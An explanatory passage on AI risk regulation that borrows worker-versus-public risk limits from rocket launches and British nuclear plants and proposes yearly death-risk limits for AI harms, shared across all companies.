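Other industries set higher risk limits for workers than for the public. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists American rocket-launch limits that allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch for the most endangered member of the launch staff, but only 1 in a million for the most endangered member of the public. It also lists British radiation dose limits for faults at nuclear plants. Workers may receive 20 times as much radiation as people outside the plant for the most frequent faults, but only five times as much for the rarest (500 mSv against 100).

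For AI, separate limits would work best when the harm stays with the person who chose the product.

| Harm | Who is at risk | Possible limit on each person's yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice from a chatbot | The user | 1 in 10,000, as for drivers |
| An AI-assisted attack on a hospital | Patients, whether or not they use AI | 1 in a million, as for factory neighbours |
| Human extinction | Everyone | 1 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 if nearly everyone gets some benefit |

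The limit for users could be even looser for someone with few alternatives, such as a sick person who lives far from any doctor. Separate limits achieve nothing for extinction, because the same event would kill both users and people who gain nothing. Users might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the stricter limit would still apply to everyone.

A single limit is simpler and harder to game. With two limits, a company might give bystanders free accounts and then call them users. A regulator could prevent this by sorting harms instead of people, so that the looser limit covered only harm people suffered through their own use of the product. A frequent chatbot user whose hospital came under attack would then have the same protection as a patient who had never used a chatbot.

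Whichever arrangement a regulator chooses, the limit has to cover every company's models together, because each person bears the combined risk. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer dangers. For example, American launch regulators used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gases and blast waves, and replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If the limit for all AI is 1 in a million a year and ten companies take equal shares, each may add only 1 in 10 million a year. An eleventh company could enter the market only if the others gave up part of their shares.
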